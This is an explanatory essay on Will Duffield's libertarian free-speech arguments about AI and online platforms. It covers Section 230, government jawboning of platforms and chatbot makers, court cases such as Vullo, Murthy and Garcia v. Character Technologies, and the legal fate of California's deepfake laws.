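# Will Duffield's free-speech case against AI regulation

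## Who is Will Duffield, and what law does his case rest on?

Will Duffield writes about online speech for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He argues that generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video at a user's request, is a tool of expression, and that the US Constitution protects it as it protects the printing press. When someone misuses such a tool, he thinks the law should pursue that person and not the toolmaker. He also thinks that limiting who may use the technology would make it more dangerous, because it would be left to governments, armies and people who already have power.

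Duffield made this case in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release and has added little to it in public since. He had worked out most of the reasoning earlier, during years of argument about social media.

### Career and record on AI

Duffield interned at Cato in the summer of 2015 and returned as a research assistant. In an alumni questionnaire from that time, the Cato Institute's *Will Duffield, Research Assistant*, he traced his interest to a pocket constitution he got at an antiwar rally in 2007 and described his work as making the case for "a self-governing internet". Many libertarians base their politics on the non-aggression principle, a rule against starting the use of force. Duffield said he had stopped taking it so seriously, having decided that it persuades only followers of John Locke. That may be why his later papers argue from case law and consequences and seldom from natural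 rights.

Duffield assisted John Samples at the Cato Institute and then became a policy analyst in its Center for Representative Government. Cato's *Will Duffield* page now lists him as an adjunct scholar, with degrees from Sarah Lawrence College and the London School of Economics. He was using the new title by July 2024, when he wrote *Will Augmented Reality Present A Moderation Problem?* (Duffield, 2024) for the technology blog Techdirt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Will Duffield* page still lists him as a policy analyst.

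His record on AI consists of two recordings. The fuller one is a long interview with Chelsea Follett for Human Progress, a Cato project. It is undated, but he talks about ChatGPT as something from the past few weeks and says a fake video of Ukraine's president, which circulated in March 2022, appeared "earlier this year". The interview therefore took place in December 2022. The other is "Panic at the Chatbot", a 16-minute episode of Cato's daily podcast, dated March 16, 2023 in Play Podcasts' *Cato Podcast* listing. According to the Cato Institute's summary, he calls many of the fears about ChatGPT unfounded.

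Cato has also published a good deal on AI by other writers. Inserra's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024) sets out the free-speech case at length, and Jennifer Huddleston and Matt Mittelsteadt have covered AI policy there. These writers' conclusions are often close to Duffield's, but they are not evidence of what he thinks.

The biggest American fights over AI law came after Duffield's interview. No statement of his has surfaced on the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Reason (2023) reported that the bill would strip AI companies of a legal shield that online services have. Nor has a statement surfaced on SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill for large models, election deepfakes (realistic fabricated media of real people, used in campaigns), or complaints about "woke AI". In the interview he objects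 to restricting access to AI, but he does not discuss a licensing regime, under which developers would need government permission to build or release certain models. His position on all of these can only be inferred.

### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment bars government, but not private companies, from restricting speech and the press. Facebook can delete a post under its own rules without raising a constitutional question, but an official's order to delete the same post does raise one. Duffield accepts this distinction, and in the interview he extends it to AI, saying that a firm is within its rights to keep its model closed so long as the choice is its own. The cases are harder when officials informally pressure a company to suppress speech they could not ban. This practice is called jawboning, and he has written a separate policy paper on it.

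The courts exclude a short list of categories from First Amendment protection, including incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, obscenity, defamation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. They also keep these categories narrow. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Falsehood alone does not remove protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. A fabricated video of a politician is therefore protected unless it defames or defrauds someone or falls under another exception.

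Outside those categories, a law that restricts speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most laws fail this test. California tried to ban the sale of violent video games to minors, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2011 because the state could not show that the games caused the harm it feared, and the industry's ratings already gave parents a way to choose. Rules that ignore content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, face an easier test. An AI rule's chance of surviving a challenge therefore depends heavily on whether a court sees it as a rule about what people may say or about a product.

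Duffield also reads "the press" as a set of technologies rather than an industry. *Circumventing Section 230* (Duffield, 2021), the main statement of his views on platform law, draws on 19th-century cases that the law professor Eugene Volokh had collected. In one of them, *Brandreth v. Lance* (1839), a New York court lifted an order that had stopped a businessman from hiring a writer and a printer to produce a hostile biography of a rival. The court lifted the order for all the defendants, not just the man who owned the press. Duffield concludes that freedom of the press belongs to anyone who uses publishing technology, and that it weakens if people cannot get access to that technology.

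He also conceded in that paper that the First Amendment does not necessarily give anyone a right to a specific communications technology. This concession is in tension with what he told Human Progress nearly two years later, that taking expressive AI tools away from people "would not just be wrong, but illegal".

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 is an ordinary statute, passed in 1996, which Congress can amend or repeal. It came out of two lawsuits. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that an online service was not liable for a libelous newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court went the other way. A user of Prodigy's message boards had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy wanted a family-friendly service, so it had content guidelines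 and deleted posts that broke them, and the judge ruled that this made it a publisher, answerable for everything on its boards. (The firm's president later pleaded guilty to financial crimes.)

Together, the two rulings gave online services a reason not to review what their users posted. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive by giving services two protections.

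The protection for hosting bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material from another "information content provider", the statute's term for anyone who creates or develops content, in whole or in part. The protection for moderating lets a service remove, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material.

Duffield gives an example of the first protection. If he posts on Facebook a libelous claim about Devin Nunes, then a California congressman, Nunes can sue him but cannot sue Facebook for carrying the post or failing to stop it. A judge would dismiss a suit against Facebook under a three-part test that Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, traces to *Barnes v. Yahoo!*. Facebook meets the test because it is an interactive computer service,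 the claim treats it as a publisher, and somebody else made the content. If Facebook instead takes the post down and Duffield sues, the moderating protection blocks his suit too.

If Facebook's staff had rewritten the post and added the libel themselves, Facebook would also be an information content provider, and Nunes could sue it. Courts have treated some services this way. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, lost its protection for profiles because it required users to state the preferences that made those profiles discriminatory. Backpage, a classified-ads site, lost its protection after it edited sex-trafficking ads to hide what they were. The protection also doesn't apply to federal criminal law or to copyright and trademark claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

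For a small company, how quickly a case is dismissed may matter as much as the result. Inserra cites estimates from Engine, a group that supports start-ups, that getting a case dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes through discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands.

### His defence of it for social media

Politicians of both parties have called Section 230 a gift to big technology companies. Duffield replies that if it is a handout, it goes to speakers and listeners. People need someone's service to speak online, and few would offer an open one if they were liable for everything strangers did with it. He writes that there would have been few printing presses if the makers of movable type had been liable for how others arranged the letters.

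He calls such services neutral tools, meaning that they are open to anyone, have real lawful uses, and work the same way for every user. A hammer is a neutral tool, and we do not sue its maker after an assault. Silk Road, the online drug market, did not qualify because it existed overwhelmingly for crime.

Duffield addresses the obvious weakness in the hammer comparison. A hammer-maker cannot take the hammer back, but a platform can watch its users and remove them, so it might seem to have a duty to use that power. He replies that platforms handle too many messages to police them without making many mistakes. He puts Facebook's traffic at roughly 100 billion messages a day. If a platform reviewed only five billion and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would still suppress five million innocent messages daily. Stricter filters would suppress more innocent messages, and human reviewers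 cost money and also make mistakes. Screening every post in advance would make Facebook very safe but leave almost nothing on it.

Duffield also makes an argument about competition. In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Duffield (2020) described Section 230 as a ladder for new entrants. He argued that Facebook could survive without it because it can pay for lawyers and filters, but Ravelry, a site for knitters, could not. Amending the law would therefore mean "sawing off the ladder" behind the incumbents. He supports this mostly by asking whether companies such as Twitch and TikTok would exist without the law, which is a fair question, but he doesn't measure the effect. Inserra cites a 2019 study that found that 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with slightly under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which face stricter liability rules. But music companies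 also have to pay for music, so liability is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

By 2023 the argument had moved to recommendation algorithms. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Section 230 should not cover YouTube's suggestions of Islamic State videos. Duffield told Lennett (2023) that a site with more material than screen space must always choose what to show, so recommending cannot be separated from publishing. The Supreme Court declined to rule on Section 230's reach because the family had little or no claim under anti-terrorism law, according to the Free Speech Center's *Gonzalez v. Google (2023)*.

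Duffield has himself written about the case that tests his position hardest, Matthew Herrick's lawsuit against Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Herrick's former boyfriend set up a fake Grindr profile in Herrick's name and used it to invite strangers to his home for violent sex. More than a thousand men responded. Herrick filed 14 police reports, obtained a protective order and asked Grindr to remove the account. When he sued Grindr for failing to prevent the abuse, the courts dismissed the case under Section 230. The law professor Danielle Citron regards results like this as indefensible. She and Benjamin Wittes proposed keeping Section 230's protection only for services that take "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses that clearly cause serious harm.

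Duffield blames the ex-boyfriend and the police, who did not enforce the order. The safety features Herrick's lawyers wanted would also have harmed people. Blocking software that disguises a user's location would have cut off gay men in countries that censor the app, and Iran or Saudi Arabia could exploit a system for identifying users. Duffield expects courts to disagree about what "reasonable" means and platforms to follow the strictest interpretation. New kinds of service might never be built.

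This is persuasive against a broad duty to police users but much less so against a narrow one. Taking down a particular profile after its victim reports it harms nobody in Tehran, though a determined harasser could make another. The law had something like that narrow duty before 1996. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a distributor who knew of specific harmful material and did nothing could be liable until a federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), read Section 230 as ending the rule. Duffield defended *Zeran* to Lennett on the ground that AOL could not review every message, but Kenneth Zeran had told AOL about the messages in question. The court argued more convincingly that a service that faces liability after each complaint will delete whatever people complain about, true or false. Duffield does seem to accept that knowledge matters on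 one point. He told Lennett that he opposes liability for sharing ad revenue with terrorists as long as the platform stops the payments once it learns who is getting them.

Duffield's 2021 paper correctly warned that plaintiffs would stop suing over speech and start suing over design. He was less accurate about how those suits would fare. In June 2020 he wrote that Snapchat would probably win the lawsuits over its speed filter, even without Section 230. The filter stamps a user's current speed on a photo, and plaintiffs blamed it for crashes. In May 2021 a federal appeals court revived one of the suits, treating it as a complaint about a product and not about anything a user had published.

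Plaintiffs now use the same approach in AI cases. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a teenager's suicide after months of chatbot conversations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes how the plaintiffs called the chatbot a defectively designed product to get past both the First Amendment and Section 230. The law professor Jess Miers said "the spirit of Section 230 is dead" at a February 2026 Cato symposium for the statute's 30th anniversary (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

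## How does Duffield say officials suppress speech without passing a law?

Suing over a product's design is one way around the protections for online speech. Officials can also get around them without a lawsuit, by telling a company what they want removed and leaving it to consider what they might do if it refuses.

Duffield (2022), in *Jawboning against Speech*, defines jawboning as using official speech "to inappropriately compel private action". An official threatens to use a real power, such as the power to prosecute or regulate, unless a company does something the official has no authority to order. The word comes from economic policy. Federal price controllers in the Second World War had little legal authority, so they scolded firms that raised prices, and the name recalls Samson, who killed a thousand men with the jawbone of an ass. President Kennedy went further, threatening steel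 producers with federal investigations and the loss of government contracts to stop a rise in prices.

### Why platforms give in

Duffield thinks jawboning moved from prices to speech because the First Amendment prevents Congress from passing a law instead. Social media let almost anyone publish, and many people hated the results. Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech. Congress could not do the same, and its members disagreed about what they wanted removed anyway. But a senator without a majority for a bill can still write a letter or question a chief executive at a hearing.

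A platform has little reason to resist official pressure, because one user's posts earn it almost nothing, while a hostile law or an antitrust case could cost it a great deal. Judge Richard Posner made the same point about credit-card companies in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had written to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified-ads site, and both did. Backpage brought them little income, so dropping it was cheaper than risking action by the sheriff. In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer also argues that internet intermediaries are structurally vulnerable to this kind of pressure. He classifies it partly by how much compulsion officials apply.

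The threat is often legislation. In July 2021 President Biden said Facebook was "killing people" by carrying vaccine misinformation, and the White House press secretary attributed most of it to about 12 people. When an interviewer asked the communications director about getting rid of Section 230, the liability shield, she said the White House was reviewing it. Repeal would have exposed Facebook to lawsuits over everything else its users posted, even though false claims about vaccines would have remained legal, so Duffield counts the remark as a threat, though a vague one.

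Officials can use antitrust law in the same way. In November 2020 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Mark Zuckerberg to close the account of Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who had fantasized on air about putting Anthony Fauci's head on a pike. Facebook had removed the video, but Zuckerberg refused to close the account, and Blumenthal said Facebook might have to be broken up. Other officials hint at prosecution by describing lawful posts as illegal, since Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal criminal charges. Duffield's 2022 Washington Examiner op-ed, *How politicians bully social media outlets into censoring users*, adds government contracts and congressional investigations to these forms of pressure.

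Duffield collected 62 demands that officials made of platforms between early 2016 and early 2021, mostly from eight congressional hearings. Facebook was a target in 41 of them. The demands became more frequent and more varied over time, but Duffield warns that they are not a representative sample and that many came with no threat. Nearly all were public, so they provide little evidence of private pressure. They are good evidence of what politicians wanted from platforms but much weaker evidence of whether platforms complied.

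### One case from each party

The case Duffield documents most closely began on March 7, 2019, when Senator Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Twitter's chief executive asking the company to remove links to blueprints for 3D-printed guns, even from private messages. Menendez named one user, @IvanTheTroll, who planned to release a blueprint for an AR-15 rifle, and said that a court order made it illegal to publish such blueprints where foreigners could see them.

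The order temporarily stopped one group, Defense Distributed, from publishing its own designs where foreigners could get them. It did not bind other designers or mention links, and it allowed people to share the files within the United States. The AR-15 design had been public for years.

Twitter suspended @IvanTheTroll on April 12. It told Menendez that the user had broken a policy against promoting weapons, but that policy covered only paid advertising. In May a spokesperson instead cited a rule against unlawful use, which did not mention printed guns. Twitter published a rule that did mention them, dated April 2019, but didn't add it to its main policy page until June.

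Duffield admits that none of this proves the letter caused the ban, but he offers a useful comparison with an earlier letter. In 2018, five senators, including Menendez, asked Twitter and other platforms to prohibit gun blueprints. That letter did not call the blueprints illegal or single out a user, and it had little effect. The 2019 letter did both, and Twitter acted within weeks.

In Duffield's Republican example, an official wanted speech kept up. In May 2020, just after Twitter attached a fact-check label to two of President Trump's tweets about postal voting, Trump tweeted that platforms were silencing conservatives and that "We will strongly regulate, or close them down" before allowing it. The next day, he signed an executive order that sought to narrow Section 230. Duffield considers this jawboning, just like Biden's demands, because a platform that carries a post out of fear has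 lost control of its own speech. He worries more about presidents than legislators because a president has more ways to hurt a company directly.

When one party pressures a company, it also gives the other party a reason to do the same. After Democrats demanded action against Russian interference, Twitter banned the distribution of hacked material. In October 2020 it used that rule to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Republicans then summoned the company to a Senate hearing for suppressing the story, and Democrats at the hearing told it to suppress more content.

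### Why courts struggle to help

Duffield found two Supreme Court precedents that set different tests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court held that the threat itself violated the First Amendment. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, a court must decide whether the government applied so much coercion or encouragement that a private decision was really the government's. Duffield prefers the *Bantam Books* test because a judge only has to find a threat, not work out why a platform acted as it did.

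Even a plaintiff who wins in court may gain little. In a 1987 case, a deputy county attorney in Arizona had threatened to prosecute a telephone company for carrying a sex line, and the company cut it off. A federal appeals court ordered the company to reconnect the line but left it free to ban adult services under its own policy. The company had First Amendment rights, and forcing it to carry the line forever would have punished it for having been threatened. In the Backpage case, the court ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring Visa and Mastercard, but neither company resumed service to the site.

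A social media user whose audience shrinks, unlike a sex line whose phone service is cut off, may not know whether they bored people, broke a rule or annoyed a senator. Duffield imagines moderators who review ten posts and find that five break the rules. Officials then demand faster removals, the platform gives its moderators less time, and they find seven violations in a similar batch. The demand led to more removals, but nobody can identify which posts came down because of it.

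The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the course of legislating. In 2019, Representative Adam Schiff wrote to Amazon about vaccine misinformation. After Amazon removed a doctors' group's videos, the group sued him. The judge found that the group had not shown a link between the letter and the removal, and added that the clause would have protected Schiff anyway. Duffield thinks a letter like Menendez's might be open to challenge because it demanded action rather than information.

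### Does jawboning require a threat?

The Cato Institute released a debate on this and other questions as a podcast, *How Does Government Jawboning Threaten Speech?* (2022). Duffield appeared with Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, and Jenin Younes of the New Civil Liberties Alliance. Younes's organization represented people suing the Biden administration on the broader theory that officials can break the law by "significantly encouraging" platforms to remove speech.

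In ordinary usage, Duffield applies the word "jawboning" to any improper demand, and he counts even a leading question as a mild case. One of his examples is Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asking Google's chief executive whether an engineer who had criticized her still worked there. In law, he wrote, jawboning requires an explicit threat.

He offered a better test two months after the paper, in the *‘So to Speak’ podcast transcript* from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. The less a threatened punishment has to do with the demand, the more likely the threat is to be jawboning. A senator who proposes a law about the speech itself is legislating, perhaps unconstitutionally, while one who threatens to break up Facebook unless it closes Bannon's account is jawboning. The breakup has little to do with that demand, since each of the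 smaller companies could still give Bannon an account. The test is useful, but under it an open threat to pass a censorship law is less likely to count as jawboning, even though a company might find that threat just as frightening.

It is harder to tell whether a platform cooperates voluntarily. An official who reports a post that already breaks the platform's rules may be helping the platform. But Duffield pointed out in the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Preview* (2024) that some platforms built special channels for such reports after members of Congress had threatened them, and he used the word "voluntarily" with apparent skepticism when he described those channels. On the FIRE podcast, he suggested mixing government reports with everyone else's so that moderators would not know which came from the government. He also said officials who think a claim is false should say so in public.

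Duffield thinks officials are free to argue. When Biden told a reporter that Elon Musk's business ties were worth looking into, Duffield did not call it jawboning, because Biden had demanded nothing. His wider definition is harder to defend. It covers threats of prosecution, but also asking a company what it does about a problem, which is a normal part of writing laws. A category that broad is not much use to a court.

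### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

The Court heard two jawboning cases on the same day in March 2024. In the first, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, of scaring insurers away from it after the Parkland school shooting. Some of the NRA's insurance programs broke state law. But according to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

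Justice Sotomayor (2024), in *National Rifle Association of America, Petitioner v. Maria T. Vullo*, held for a unanimous Court that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may condemn a group as forcefully as they like and try to persuade others, but they may not use state power to punish or suppress its views through a third party. Courts should ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech in this way, and an offer to overlook violations counts as such a threat.

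The Court relied on *Bantam Books*, as Duffield had hoped, but Sotomayor contradicted him when she accepted that a threat "need not be explicit". He should have expected this, because his own paper describes how Posner found a threat in the sheriff's letter although the sheriff had never directly made one.

The second case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, arose from the Biden administration's dealings with platforms over COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw it out 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. The Court acknowledged that officials had played a part in some moderation decisions but found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and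 often used their own judgment.

Duffield predicted that the Supreme Court would decide *Murthy* under *Bantam Books*, and he thought Missouri and Louisiana could get past the standing problem. He was wrong about both. His 2022 account of why such suits fail held up much better, because the plaintiffs lost for lack of the proof he had said they would struggle to find. That finding should also make readers cautious about his 62 examples, since a list of public demands cannot show which removals officials caused if a court with thousands of pages of internal messages could not tell.

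The NRA gained little from its victory. In July 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*. The next regulator who tries this will have a harder time claiming the law was unclear.

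### His remedies, and the Kimmel case

Duffield expected little from courts, so he turned to Congress and the voters. The Speech or Debate Clause shields members of Congress from the courts, but each chamber can discipline its own members. He suggested a rule against "demanding the private suppression or deprioritization of protected speech". Each party complains about the other's bullying, so both might prefer a general ban to further escalation. Failing that, voters can elect politicians who leave platforms alone.

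These are weak remedies for the problem he describes. A House rule does not bind the White House, the FBI or a state insurance regulator, which have the most direct ways to hurt a company. Members would also have to punish their own allies. Duffield concedes that voters may dislike jawboning in general and still support their own side's demands. Voters also cannot react to threats they never hear about, and Sotomayor called the ballot box "an especially poor check" on threats made behind closed doors.

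Duffield has since moved toward supporting legislation. On the FIRE podcast he called a bill to restrict agency employees' demands for content removal a good first step. By March 2024 he wanted Congress to make the government publish what it says to platforms and keep the records, so that officials could not use self-deleting messages. His 2022 paper had dismissed transparency as impractical for platforms, which would have to explain thousands of decisions a minute, but publishing an agency's emails is far easier. FIRE (2025) has drafted a disclosure law of this kind, though it told the Senate that officials also need to face consequences. The JAWBONE Act, a bipartisan bill against government censorship threats, followed in 2026, and Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) quoted Duffield's paper in support of it.

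Disclosure would have made no difference in the best-known recent case, because the official spoke publicly, on a podcast. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations, was angry about a monologue by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. According to LateNighter, Carr said "we can do this the easy way, or the hard way" and warned of more work for the FCC if companies did not act. Two owners of ABC affiliates dropped the show. Disney, which owns ABC, suspended Kimmel within hours and reinstated him a week later, according to *How the FCC Chair Unplugged Jimmy Kimmel* (Columbus, 2025). Carr later told senators that the companies had decided "on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Chairman Carr Defends Jimmy Kimmel Remarks to Congress* (2025).

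The facts closely fit *Vullo* because a regulator with direct authority named a speaker and hinted at consequences. Yet Kimmel returned because of a public backlash, without a court order. The pressure continued after another Kimmel joke, when the FCC made eight Disney-owned stations apply early to renew their licenses. Carr called the early renewals unrelated to the joke, according to Fox News' *FCC boss Brendan Carr maintains early ABC license renewal is about DEI*. In September 2026, Kimmel told viewers that ABC would not air an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate. The campaign group Free Press blames Carr in *Latest Kimmel Censorship Is Part of the Trump FCC's Lawless Crusade* (2026).

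Duffield had warned in 2022 that an official with many powers can wait and find a less direct way to carry out a threat. That supports his doubts about judicial remedies, although broadcasters are unusually exposed because they need federal licenses and websites do not. No comment by Duffield on Kimmel has surfaced. His colleagues Thomas Berry and David Inserra discussed the suspension in the Cato Institute's *Protecting Expression in Crisis*.

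### Pressure on chatbots

Duffield has not publicly applied his argument to chatbot answers, but his example of the hurried moderators fits them well. If a company changes a model's training or standing instructions to please an official, the answers change for millions of people and nobody receives a removal notice. Often only the company will know, and it has the most to lose by complaining.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be violating the state's consumer-protection law. As in the Menendez letter, an official objected to an opinion and described it as a possible legal violation. But Bailey could sue the companies himself, and the Speech or Debate Clause does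 not protect a state attorney general. If courts treat a chatbot's answer as protected speech, *Vullo* would give the companies a good argument. Bailey's best reply would be that a company deceives its customers if it advertises a neutral product and sells a slanted one.

An executive order signed the same month, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favor. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if an agency cancels over a breach.

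As a buyer, an agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits can reasonably require it to avoid political topics, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. By Duffield's test this is not jawboning, because a company that fails to supply a neutral model loses only the sale of that model. In 2024 he described a contrasting case, in which the Defense Department phones Amazon about a website Amazon hosts while the company is bidding for a huge computing contract. Amazon takes down the website without anyone having to mention the contract.

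The order would start to resemble that phone call if an agency used a contract to change the answers a company gives the public. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2013, holding that the government may set terms for a program it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that program. The line is harder to keep with AI because it may be cheaper for a company to train one model for everybody than a separate one for the government. The term "ideologically neutral" is also vague enough to leave officials plenty of room for informal complaints.

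The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the designation in court as retaliation for its speech, and courts issued split rulings in 2026.

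## Does Duffield think AI output is protected speech, and who should answer for misuse?

Whether an AI company could use *Vullo* against a meddling official depends on whether the First Amendment covers what its chatbot produces. Duffield thinks the First Amendment covers generative AI, and he told Human Progress why in a few sentences. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Generative AI is a tool that people use to express themselves.
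2. At the founding, only the pen and the printing press could record a speaker's ideas and carry them beyond the range of a voice. Courts have since protected new expressive technologies as they protected the press.
3. The newness of a tool is no reason to treat it differently.
4. Taking generative AI away from people would therefore be unlawful.

The history is less consistent than Duffield suggests. The Supreme Court refused to protect films in 1915 and didn't reverse itself until 1952, and broadcasters, unlike newspapers, still need a federal license. But the trend supports his argument. When the Court struck down California's video game law in 2011, it repeated that the basic principles of free speech do not vary with the medium.

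The first step is more open to attack. A printing press reproduces words that somebody has already chosen, while a chatbot produces new ones.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in the Washington University Law Review that AI output is not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. An AI system has no constitutional rights of its own. Its developers built it to produce almost any output, cannot predict what it will produce and would reject much of it, so Salib says they are no more the speakers than parents are when their child talks. The user isn't the speaker either, because the user wanted something new, and asking a friend a question doesn't make the answer your own speech. Companies have speech rights only because the people in them do, so he concludes that the company isn't speaking either.

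Salib thinks that safety laws against catastrophic misuse must limit what models output, and that courts applying strict scrutiny could strike down the best of these laws. He would still give outputs some protection. If courts treat an output like the words of a foreign speaker whom Americans want to hear, a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest would be enough to justify a restriction. If they treat it as a tool for producing speech, they would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is also easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. The second approach is awkward for Duffield, who calls generative AI a tool because he wants it to have the full protection of the press.

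Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, agrees that AI has no more rights than a toaster, but he considers how restrictions on AI would affect people. If someone uses a model to write criticism of the president, the model is that person's instrument, so a ban on the text restricts the person. Even when no human is speaking, a restriction can affect readers. A law forbidding chatbots to say anything negative about the president would violate the rights of the people who talk to them.

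Sunstein finds support for readers' rights in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist. He had no First Amendment right to enter the country, but the Supreme Court recognized that the American professors who had invited him had a right to hear him. The professors still lost, because the Court accepted the government's stated reason for refusing the visa under much the same lenient standard that Salib would use. Courts defer to the government more on immigration than on most subjects, so that standard may not apply to a law about chatbots. Sunstein calls it an open question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from AI.

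Salib's argument works best for a chatbot in open-ended conversation and worst for the uses Duffield likes to describe. In one of these, a young man with a lawn-mowing business struggled with professional emails, so he typed a rough version of what he meant and ChatGPT turned it into business English. He knew what he wanted to say and sent the email as his own message, so it should probably count as his speech.

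The best-known ruling so far came in a case of the open-ended kind, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, and compared its product to media that courts already protect. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. She wanted to know how the product and those media were alike, and wrote, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Duffield does not explain why they are speech either.

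Conway did let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which is close to Sunstein's approach. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what answers a model may give. An appeals court might have resolved the question, but Legal Newsline reported that the families and the company agreed in principle to settle in January 2026.

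### Why he worries less about deepfakes

Election deepfakes raise an easier legal question, because a person makes and posts the video. Duffield is also less worried about them than most people. He argues that whether a fake deceives people depends mainly on the context in which they see it. In March 2022 someone, probably the Russian government, released a video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. Only days earlier Zelensky had been on the streets of Kyiv urging them to fight, so a surrender made no sense and people did not believe the video.

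That example suits his argument unusually well because Zelensky was one of the most closely watched people in the world that month, and viewers already had good evidence against the video. Few candidates for a state legislature get that much attention. A forger can also pick a believable context. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and encouraged them not to vote. The calls don't prove that anyone stayed home, but campaigns do call people just before an election, so receiving one would not have revealed that it was fake.

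The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) summarizes conflicting expert evidence on the same issue from a lawsuit over Hawaii's deepfake law. One of the state's experts, Alvarez, called political deepfakes realistic and "sticky", and said they can spread too quickly for corrections to work. The challengers' expert, Lucas, replied that written misinformation is also convincing and sticky and spreads quickly, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced its spread.

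Lucas's evidence helps Duffield, because a special law for video is hard to justify if video is no more dangerous than text. But it doesn't show that context protects people, since people believe written lies too. Another state expert, West, said that deepfakes can lead people to dismiss real evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. Duffield did not address this harm, which doesn't require anyone to believe a particular deepfake.

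### What happened to the deepfake laws

In September 2024, California passed AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such content when users reported it. Christopher Kohls had made a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly denounced it. Kohls sued within minutes of Newsom's signature, according to his lawyers' account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

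Judge Mendez (2025) struck down California's AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections but found the law much broader than that interest required. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, explains the reasoning. Defamation and fraud usually involve actual harm, but AB 2839 covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to cause it, and let any recipient sue, not just the candidate. Parody had to carry a label, which could fill a phone's whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He thought the state could rely on fact-checking and public education instead.

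Mendez struck down AB 2655 on a different ground, ruling that it violated Section 230 (The Washington Times, 2025). California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026. The appeal appears to be undecided.

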